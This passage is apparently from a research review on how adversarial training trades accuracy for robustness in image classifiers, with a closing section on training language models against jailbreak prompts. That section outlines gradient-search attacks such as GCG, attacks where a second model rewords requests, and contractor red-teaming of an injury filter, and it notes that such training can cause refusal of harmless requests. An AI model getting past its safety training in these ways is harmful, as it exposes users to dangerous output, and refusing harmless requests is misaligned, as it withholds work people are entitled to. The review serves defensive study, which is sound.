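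Write p for the true probabilities, p_θ for the model's, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. The usual robust error and Pang and colleagues' replacement, SCORE, are

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

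SCORE's only change is to compare the prediction for x′ with the true probabilities at x′. A model that outputs the true probabilities everywhere then has zero error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

SCORE resolves the conflict partly by no longer counting some successful attacks as errors. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, an attacked input looks like an ordinary input of the other class. A model that outputs the true probabilities has no error under SCORE, even though the attack lowers its accuracy below 1%. For real images, Pang and colleagues assume that permitted changes never alter the correct label, and they measure robust accuracy in the usual way.

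Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so SCORE cannot serve directly as a training loss. Pang and colleagues show that if a true distance replaces the KL divergence, SCORE is at most the usual robust error plus a constant that depends only on the data. Minimising the usual error therefore also pushes SCORE down, at least until the model becomes smoother than the data. Plain distances trained poorly, so they used the squared error. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the averages over five runs, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, were:

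| Method | Loss | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | KL | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Squared error | 82.1% | 49.4% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.5% | 49.4% |

With the new loss, TRADES gained two points of standard accuracy without losing robustness, while ordinary adversarial training gained a point of robustness instead. Both results improve the trade-off, but they are weak evidence for the explanation, because the new loss still compares each attacked image with the target for the original image. The two losses also used different learning rates. In a preliminary test of ordinary adversarial training with squared error, halving the learning rate raised standard accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.6, so routine tuning can matter as much as the change of loss.

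The best value of β also depends on the rest of the set-up. Pang and colleagues repeated the sweep with squared error, using a larger network and adding a million synthetic training images. Lowering β from the usual 6 to 3 raised standard accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 61%. At β = 2, standard accuracy reached 89.3% and robust accuracy fell to 60.1%.

Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains in practice, which they attribute to limited training data.

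### Images near the decision boundary

Adversarial training normally applies the same ε to every image, although some images are much harder to defend. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that excessive margins become more common as ε grows, especially for images near the decision boundary. Researchers have disagreed about whether to give such images more or less weight in training.

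Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified boundary images, which the network labelled correctly but could mislabel after a change of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. For these images, they reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or removed it. Robust accuracy barely changed, while standard accuracy varied with the strength of the perturbation and improved at a suitable strength. When they made the same reductions for all the other images, robust accuracy fell sharply.

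Full-strength attacks on boundary images therefore appear to reduce standard accuracy somewhat while adding almost no robustness. Wang and colleagues suggest that these attacks produce no pattern that a network can apply to new images and only make the boundary more complicated.

The training method uses weaker perturbations on boundary images. It also takes two differently cropped or recoloured versions of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The network is trained so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions, which is meant to make its internal response change gradually with the input. Compared with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method raised standard accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-100, standard accuracy rose from 56.6% to 58.5%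 and robust accuracy from 25.0% to 25.7%. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy hardly changed. The finding about boundary images is clearer than the benefit of using it in training.

Work on memorisation supports the same conclusion. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. In adversarial training, the network began to fit the hardest 10,000 only after the learning rate dropped, and its robust accuracy on test images began to fall quickly at the same time. In standard training, test accuracy declined only slightly at that stage. Removing hard images partway through adversarial training improved robust accuracy on test images. Hard images did more harm at a larger ε, because an attack makes a hard image much harder to fit but hardly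 affects an easy one.

Changes to the method have recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, put the typical drop in standard accuracy at more than ten points for methods without extra data, and estimate that the best robust accuracy had risen by about one point a year since 2018. They also trained a ResNet-18 with each of four methods. For more than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, the four networks either all withstood a ten-step PGD attack or all failed. They conclude that adversarial training should not require an attacked image to keep its original class. But the four networks shared an architecture and 50,000 training images, so a shortage of data or capacity could also explain the overlap, as could images that no classifier can defend.

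### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

A developer can also combine two trained networks, one accurate and one robust, without changing how either is trained. *MixedNUTS* (2024) takes a weighted average of their predicted probabilities. This works if the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose there are two classes, and the combined classifier averages the two networks' probabilities with 60% of the weight on the robust network and 40% on the accurate one. The combined answer is right when the average for the correct class is above 0.5. On an attacked picture, the robust network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the accurate network gives it 0, so the average is 0.54 and the combined answer is right. On an ordinary picture that the robust network gets wrong, it gives the correct class 0.4 and the accurate network gives it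 1, so the average is 0.64 and the combined answer is also right. If the robust network were as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers, it would give the correct class only 0.1 on the second picture, and the combined answer would be wrong because the average would fall to 0.46.

*MixedNUTS* increases this difference in confidence by transforming the robust network's scores before averaging. The transformation has three settings, which a grid search chooses along with the mixing weight, and it has almost no effect on the robust network's own accuracy. The combined classifiers reached these accuracies:

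| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 58.5% |

These figures are far above those for ResNet-18, but mostly because the networks being combined are better. The robust networks were among the best on RobustBench, and the accurate ones had trained on large additional datasets. The CIFAR-10 combination has about 500 million parameters, and both networks must process every image.

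The result is still evidence about whether the trade-off is inherent, because a mixture is itself a classifier and any theorem about all classifiers applies to it. If the mixture's measured robustness is close to its true robustness, then a classifier can have both 70% robust accuracy and 95% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a single adversarially trained network that does worse must be losing accuracy for some reason other than an inherent trade-off.

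### Adversarial images that raise standard accuracy

Under some conditions, training on adversarial images makes a network better on ordinary ones. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) achieved this in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* with AdvProp, a method that changes the network's batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the activity inside the network using its mean and spread over the current batch of images. Adversarial and ordinary images produce different means and spreads, so a layer that processes both uses statistics that suit neither.

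AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalisation layers:

1. The program attacks a batch of images, using the auxiliary layers to compute the attack.
2. It passes the original images through the main layers and the attacked images through the auxiliary ones.
3. It adds the two losses and updates the weights, nearly all of which both kinds of image share.
4. After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers.

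For EfficientNet-B7, a large network of the time, AdvProp raised accuracy by 0.7 points on standard ImageNet, 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, whose pictures have blur, noise and similar damage, and 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. Larger networks gained more. Xie and colleagues regard the attacked images as additional training data that prevents overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues gave the same explanation for early cases in which adversarial training helped.

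AdvProp does not remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because the finished network is built for ordinary images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) contrasts this with normal adversarial training, where the same layers have to handle both ordinary and adversarial images when the network is in use. AdvProp improves accuracy on ordinary, damaged and difficult pictures, but no attacker chose these pictures to fool this particular network. Training also takes much more computation, as *Fast AdvProp* (2022) notes. AdvProp does show that adversarial images need not damage the shared weights, so some of the harm in ordinary adversarial training may come from processing two different kinds of input with the same statistics.

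Robust networks can also be better starting points for other tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and standard ImageNet networks after further training on 12 classification datasets, and also on locating and outlining objects. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the standard ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. Accuracy on the original task is therefore an incomplete measure of how adversarial training affects a network, since a network can lose some accuracy there and still learn features that are more useful elsewhere. But the comparison concerned performance on the new tasks without attacks, so the robust networks may have lost their resistance to attack during the further training.

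### Robustness during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a new and usually smaller dataset. It is the closest counterpart in image classification to the post-training of language models, though its usual purpose is to teach a new task rather than to make the model safer. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked robustness during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, already trained on 14 million images, on five datasets with seven methods. They did not use adversarial training, and they tested with an ε of only 1/255.

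On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, standard accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues attribute the early rise to the newly added weights, which start out random and must first be trained to use the features the network has already learned. They attribute the later fall to the network learning non-robust features specific to the new dataset. The experiment measured both accuracies but did not examine the features, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

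The strength of the conflict depended on the task. Robust accuracy stayed fairly stable as standard accuracy approached its maximum on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in the original training data. But it fell steeply over the last ten points of standard accuracy on Caltech-256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds, where classes differ in fine details.

The fine-tuning method also affected the trade-off. Li and colleagues plotted the best combinations of standard and robust accuracy that each method reached during training and measured the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area is better. On CIFAR-10, the area was 0.11 when every weight was updated and 0.21 with BitFit, which updates only the constants added within each layer. On Caltech-256, it was 0.26 when every weight was updated and 0.34 with Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules and leaves the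 original weights unchanged. Updating fewer weights did not always help. Training only the final layer did worse than updating every weight on both datasets, with areas of 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on Caltech-256.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as photographs or sketches. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose and then levelled off, without the decline seen under attack. A developer who tested only on unfamiliar styles would miss the loss of adversarial robustness.

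Developers can also use adversarial training during fine-tuning. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, did so on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found that a few weights received most of the gradient (in one vision transformer, the top 5% received 68%). Updating only such weights, 3.6% of the network, gave higher robust accuracy than updating all the weights. It also beat LoRA, a popular method that restricts how the weights can change, by about three points in both standard and robust accuracy.

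This suggests that some changes made by full adversarial fine-tuning are unnecessary for robustness. However, the important weights also affect standard accuracy. Setting the top 5% to zero in a robust network lowered robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7% and standard accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%.

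## Experiments that add data, model size and compute

If adversarial training reduces accuracy because there is too little data or the network is too small, the reduction should shrink as researchers add training images, weights and compute. Two early experiments seem to give conflicting results.

### Two trends that seem to conflict

Tsipras and colleagues trained normal and robust networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few images, adversarial training could raise standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, this benefit shrank and the robust networks became less accurate than the normal ones. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with between 1,250 and 50,000 images and found the opposite. The robust network's disadvantage was largest with few images and shrank as they added more, so they thought it might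 vanish with unlimited data.

The designs differ in several ways:

| | Tsipras and colleagues | Raghunathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | Narrow ResNet | WideResNet-40-2, about twice as wide |
| ε in training | 4/255 by default | 1/255 and 2/255 |
| Training batches | Attacked images only | Half attacked, half unmodified |
| Accuracy cost with all 50,000 images | 5.7 points | 0.5 and 1.9 points |

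The results agree when the settings are similar. Tsipras and colleagues also trained a network at 2/255 with half of each batch unmodified. With the full training set, it lost 2.1 points of accuracy, close to the 1.9 points that Raghunathan and colleagues measured. The results therefore conflict only on the trend at smaller training set sizes. The conflict is also milder on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, because Tsipras and colleagues saw little benefit at small sizes on CIFAR-10.

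The strength of the attack may explain the rest. In Chen and colleagues' theorem for weak attacks, the gap first grows and then shrinks as data is added, and a stronger attack means it takes more data before the gap starts to shrink. With 50,000 training images, the gap may still be growing at 4/255 but already shrinking at 1/255 or 2/255.

Network size is another possible cause. Raghunathan and colleagues' network could fit attacked training images only for attacks up to 2/255. A narrower network at 4/255 probably could not fit them all, and extra images do little for a network that is too small. Neither paper varied the attack, the batches and the network separately, so the cause remains uncertain. Both experiments also stop at 50,000 images, so their trends are weak evidence about unlimited data.

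### Half a million unlabelled images

Going further required more pictures of the same ten classes. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues used robust self-training, in which a normally trained network guesses the labels of extra images. Raghunathan and colleagues measured its effect on both kinds of accuracy. They used 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 comes. The network was a WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as a basic ResNet. At 8/255, under a PGD attack, the results were:

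| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Normal self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES self-training | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training raised both standard and robust accuracy with both robust training methods. With ordinary adversarial training, it recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of standard accuracy that Mądry's network had lost. Part of this gain may have come from a change in the loss, which weighted unmodified and attacked images equally in self-training. But Tsipras and colleagues found that such mixing usually lowers robust accuracy by about as much as it raises standard accuracy, whereas here robust accuracy rose by almost 13 points.

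The extra images also helped normal training. The remaining accuracy gap is 3.4 points when measured against the original normal network, but 4.6 points against a normal network that used the same unlabelled images. Later papers with much larger training sets rarely include this second comparison, so they can make the remaining gap look smaller than it is.

The guessed labels mattered as well as the images. Carmon and colleagues tried a variant without them, which used the unlabelled images only to train the network to give the same answer for an image and its attacked version. It reached 83.2% standard and 56.5% robust accuracy, about the same as TRADES without extra images.

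With weaker attacks, self-training removed the loss of standard accuracy. At 2/255, a self-trained network had 95.2% standard accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a normal network and 92.7% for an adversarially trained one, though only the self-trained network had used unlabelled images. Self-training improved standard accuracy about three times as much with small labelled training sets as with large ones.

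### Generated images

Later groups replaced real photographs with generated ones. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures that resemble its training set, and it can produce as many as a developer wants. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used up to 300 million different generated images. A year later, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, obtained better results with a different type of network. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the main steps on CIFAR-10 were:

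| Year | Work | Network | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
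| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Vision transformer ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

At first, generated images improved only robustness. Between 2019 and 2021, robust accuracy rose by 6.6 points while standard accuracy fell by about one point, even though the network was much larger. The number of images seems to have mattered little for standard accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 88.54% standard and 64.20% robust accuracy on the larger network with one million generated images. Gowal and colleagues used a hundred times as many and trained two and a half times as long, but gained only 0.2 points of standard accuracy and 1.9 points of robust accuracy.

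Better images made a bigger difference. Zekai Wang and colleagues used half as many images as Gowal and colleagues, from a newer diffusion model, and trained the same architecture for the same number of steps. Standard accuracy rose by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 4.6. The diffusion model had learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so those images already contained much of the information needed for these gains, but earlier adversarial training had failed to extract it.

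Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained a vision transformer of 85 million weights several times, changing only the proportion of generated images in the training data. With robust accuracy measured under a 40-step PGD attack, the results included:

| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
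| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

All the runs were the same length, so the gains of about 17 points in both standard and robust accuracy came from the data, not extra computation. The starting point is unusually low because vision transformers badly overfit small datasets. Other architectures have less to gain, since adversarially trained WideResNets reach about 87% standard accuracy without generated images.

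### A scaling law for robust training

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far this approach could go by training eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They almost always used each image only once. The images came from seven generator set-ups of different quality, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) ranging from 1.65 for the best to 35.54 for the worst. FID is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely.

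If N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and F the FID, their formula for the loss on attacked test images can be written as

$$L(N, D, F) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{v}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{u}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third term doesn't depend on either, so it is the lowest loss that scaling alone can reach. All the other letters are constants. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of them to 40 training runs with the best generator, and fitted u and v to runs with three other generators. The formula then accurately predicted the loss for two generators that they had left out of the fitting.

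The fitted minimum loss is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76. Training on unlimited images from an imperfect generator would therefore still leave some avoidable loss.

The formula also shows how best to spend a computing budget. For these networks, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is about 7,822 × N × D. Minimising the loss for a fixed budget gives

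$$N \propto C^{0.48}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.52}$$

where C is the number of operations. A hundredfold increase in computation should therefore pay for a network about nine times as large and about eleven times as many images. By this standard, Zekai Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their budget. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large, which had 93.11% standard and 71.59% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher, and standard accuracy was almost unchanged.

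The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy on attacked images is also about 90%, and that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their best run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates to nearly a billion times as much compute.

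Such a long extrapolation can only be rough, although two other ways of fitting the data led to similar conclusions. It also assumes the same kind of network and training method, so the plateau is not a limit on every possible classifier. The forecast doesn't include the drop in accuracy on ordinary images. The formula uses the TRADES loss, which combines errors on ordinary and attacked images, and Bartoldson and colleagues convert it only into robust accuracy.

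### Attacked images that people mislabel

To find out why robust accuracy might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The three team members then did the same for the original images.

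On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. If the people had also recognised all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. Others showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

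This weakens the assumption that changes of 8/255 never alter what a CIFAR-10 picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues had shown the problem clearly on MNIST, but their colour examples used larger changes than the standard tests. Bartoldson and colleagues found it in about 7% of the test set at 8/255. They also report preliminary evidence that attacks during training create such images. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a network the wrong label for an altered picture. That could lower standard accuracy at 8/255, and more data of the same kind would not help.

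The exact numbers are less certain. Three raters from one team are a small and possibly biased sample, and people who know how an attack works may judge images differently. The rule for validity also ignores whether the raters recognised the original image. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the network misclassified 632 of the 2,629 even without an attack, so some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack.

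The study also does not measure human robust accuracy. AutoAttack optimized the changes to fool the network, and changes designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. The estimate of 90.46% depends on which network AutoAttack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. The match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau may therefore be partly a coincidence.

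### Vision transformers on small images

Wu and colleagues' result shows how much the forecast depends on the type of network. They used vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Their largest had 302 million weights and processed about 500 million training images, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. It had only 50 million different generated images to learn from, and those were of slightly lower quality, but it exceeded that network's standard accuracy by 2.1 points and its robust accuracy by 1.3 points.

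Some of the difference in standard accuracy may come from the TRADES weight β, which sets the emphasis on robustness. Wu and colleagues used β = 3 on CIFAR-10, while Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5. In Wu and colleagues' tests on the smaller transformer, the results were:

| Weight β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 71.1% |
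| 5 | 93.4% | 71.0% |
| 6 | 93.1% | 70.7% |

When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 without extra data, increasing β from 2 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered standard accuracy by 3.5. For the transformer trained with 50 million generated images, a higher β in this range did not make the network more robust, and the usual value of 5 or 6 would have lowered standard accuracy by one or two points.

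Longer training and a larger network each helped too. Tripling the length of training raised standard accuracy from 94.35% to 94.92% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%. Using the larger network instead raised them to 94.75% and 72.17%. On CIFAR-100, the larger transformer had 82.45% standard and 44.07% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for Zekai Wang and colleagues' WideResNet.

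Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench includes no models published after 2024. Its most robust CIFAR-10 entry is MeanSparse, a modified WideResNet-94-16 with 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the 74.97% of Wu and colleagues' transformer. But an adapted attack lowers MeanSparse's robust accuracy to 73.10%, and Wu and colleagues report only AutoAttack results for their transformer, so either network could be more robust.

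### A billion web images

Wang, Li and colleagues applied the same approach to ImageNet in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their method, AdvXL, saves computation by doing most of the training on shrunken images with attacks of only one or two steps. The network then trains briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks.

In a small test of this schedule, one-step attacks in the first stage gave the same robust accuracy as three-step attacks (52.5%) with half the computation. Standard accuracy was slightly higher, at 73.0% compared with 71.8%. Without the final stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

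Most of the web images have captions instead of class labels. A fixed text model turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learns to produce a matching list from the picture. The attack changes the picture to make the two lists match less closely. This is adversarial training for a vision-language model, although only the image network is trained.

Wang and colleagues increased the network, the data and the length of training in stages. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255, the results included:

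| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images processed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 0.3 billion | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 0.3 billion | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 0.3 billion | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 0.8 billion | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
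| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.2 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Each of the first four rows changes one thing. A larger network, more varied images and longer training all raised both standard and robust accuracy. The biggest gains came in the last two rows, where several things changed together. An even larger network added little robustness without more data. Trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-H/14 was only 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L/16, though 1.7 points more accurate on ordinary images.

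The largest AdvXL network, with a billion weights, reached 83.9% standard accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the best earlier network in the comparison. It was also more robust to two kinds of attack not used in its training, one that limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs and one that limits the sum of all the changes.

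Wang and colleagues did not train a network on the same data without adversarial training, so we can only estimate how much accuracy adversarial training lost by comparing AdvXL with other published models. Bunzel lists a best standard accuracy of 91.0% on ImageNet and a median of 82.6% across published models. The AdvXL network is 7.1 points below the best and 1.3 above the median. The median includes many weaker and older models, so a network trained normally at AdvXL's scale would probably score closer to the best.

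*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* examines whether scale also makes ordinary models harder to fool. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, including the vision-language models CLIP and SigLIP. The attacks used images altered with coloured masks, blur, unusual artistic styles and similar changes. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the share of attacks that succeeded, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of 13.4 points.

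Larger models also tended to have more training data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Data quality also mattered. DINOv2, trained on a carefully selected dataset, was slightly harder to fool than SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data. But none of the attacks searched for the worst small change to each pixel, and most of the models had no adversarial training. The study therefore cannot show that scale removes the need for adversarial training, or how much accuracy these models would lose from it.

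### The cost that remains

The standard accuracy of the best robust networks can be compared with two references from Bunzel, a normally trained network of the same or a related architecture and the best normal model of any kind:

| Robust network | Standard accuracy | Below a similar normal network | Below the best normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zekai Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 3.6 points | 7.1 points |
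| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 1.7 points | 5.8 points |
| Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | No match available | 3.7 points |
| Wang and colleagues, AdvXL on ImageNet | 83.9% | No match available | 7.1 points |

The 1.7-point loss is approximate because it is measured against the 95.34% accuracy of a WideResNet-40-8, which Bunzel uses as a stand-in for very large WideResNets. Measured against a WideResNet-28-10, which has a published accuracy of 96.0%, the loss would be 2.3 points. The true losses may be somewhat higher, because neither reference network was trained on generated images, and unlabelled images added 1.2 points to the accuracy of normal training in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment.

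Wu and colleagues' transformer is more accurate than both of Mądry's CIFAR-10 networks, including the normally trained one, and far more robust. Unless a stronger attack cuts the transformer's robust accuracy by about 30 points, the original 7.9-point loss in accuracy was not inherent to the task. Some loss may still be unavoidable, because the best normally trained model reaches 99.5% accuracy and no robust network comes near that.

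It is harder to tell what recovered the lost points, because between Carmon and colleagues' work and Wu and colleagues' work the networks grew, the images improved, training became longer and training settings changed. Wu and colleagues' test of image proportions isolates the effect of generated data for one transformer, and the first rows of the AdvXL table isolate single changes on ImageNet. Zekai Wang and colleagues' gain over Gowal and colleagues probably came from better images, but other training details may have contributed.

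The increase in computation is clearer. In Bartoldson and colleagues' set-up, each adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as a normal step, mostly because of the ten-step attack on each image. By their formula, normal training of a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Their best robust network took over 10²¹, more than 3,000 times as many. The attack accounts for a factor of nine, the larger number of training images for a factor of 50, and the larger network for a factor of roughly ten. Generating the images takes further computation.

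The returns also diminish. Bartoldson and colleagues used roughly seven times the computation of Zekai Wang and colleagues' best run and gained 0.4 points of standard accuracy and 3.0 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet, AdvXL used about 12 times the computation of the previous best network and gained 5.0 points of standard accuracy and 11.4 points of robust accuracy. Zeyu Wang and colleagues estimate that AdvXL would have needed about 250 times the previous network's computation without its less compute-intensive first stage.

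Developers who need a small network cannot recover as much accuracy. Gowal and colleagues also trained a variant of ResNet-18 with 100 million generated images, 2,000 times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. It had 87.35% standard accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy. Bunzel gives 93.02% standard accuracy for a normally trained ResNet-18, almost six points higher.

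## Experiments that train language models against adversarial prompts

In the image experiments, the attacker can make only small changes to an image, and the classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels. An attacker can send a chatbot any prompt, and the chatbot can answer with any text. Adversarial training for chatbots therefore needs a different objective, and it can make the model less capable or cause it to refuse harmless requests.

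### Attacks and losses in text

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a language model's safety training. Some attacks use the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads, that makes it more likely to comply with a harmful request. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds the string to the end of the prompt. In other attacks, a second language model rewords the request until some version succeeds.

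An image classifier should keep its label when a picture changes slightly. As Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out, a chatbot has to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. Many methods therefore train on a harmful request x together with a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. They look for the attack δ that makes ŷ most likely and then adjust the weights to minimise

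$$-\log f_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\,|\,x_u)$$

where f_θ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalises the harmful answer. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, with prompt x_u and answer y_u, because otherwise it could reduce the loss by refusing everything. It has the same role as the loss on unmodified images in TRADES.

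Researchers measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A stronger attack might succeed more often, as with images. They measure capability with tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MT-Bench, a set of graded conversations. To test for over-refusal, they usually use XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and measure compliance, the share of these requests that a model answers.

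### A filter for injurious text

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, avoided open-ended answers by training a filter. A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. The filter, a smaller classifier model, rejected any fourth sentence that it labelled as describing a character getting hurt.

Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, mostly drawn from fan fiction. Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote examples describing injuries that the classifier accepted. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors wrote more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the same number of examples, replacing some of the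 original ones with adversarial ones.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It did not reduce performance on ordinary text. In a test set of 100,033 examples, 2,447 of them injurious, the first and last classifiers each missed two injurious ones. The first wrongly rejected 25.5% of the harmless examples and the last 24.5%. Human raters judged the filtered sentences about as good as unfiltered ones.

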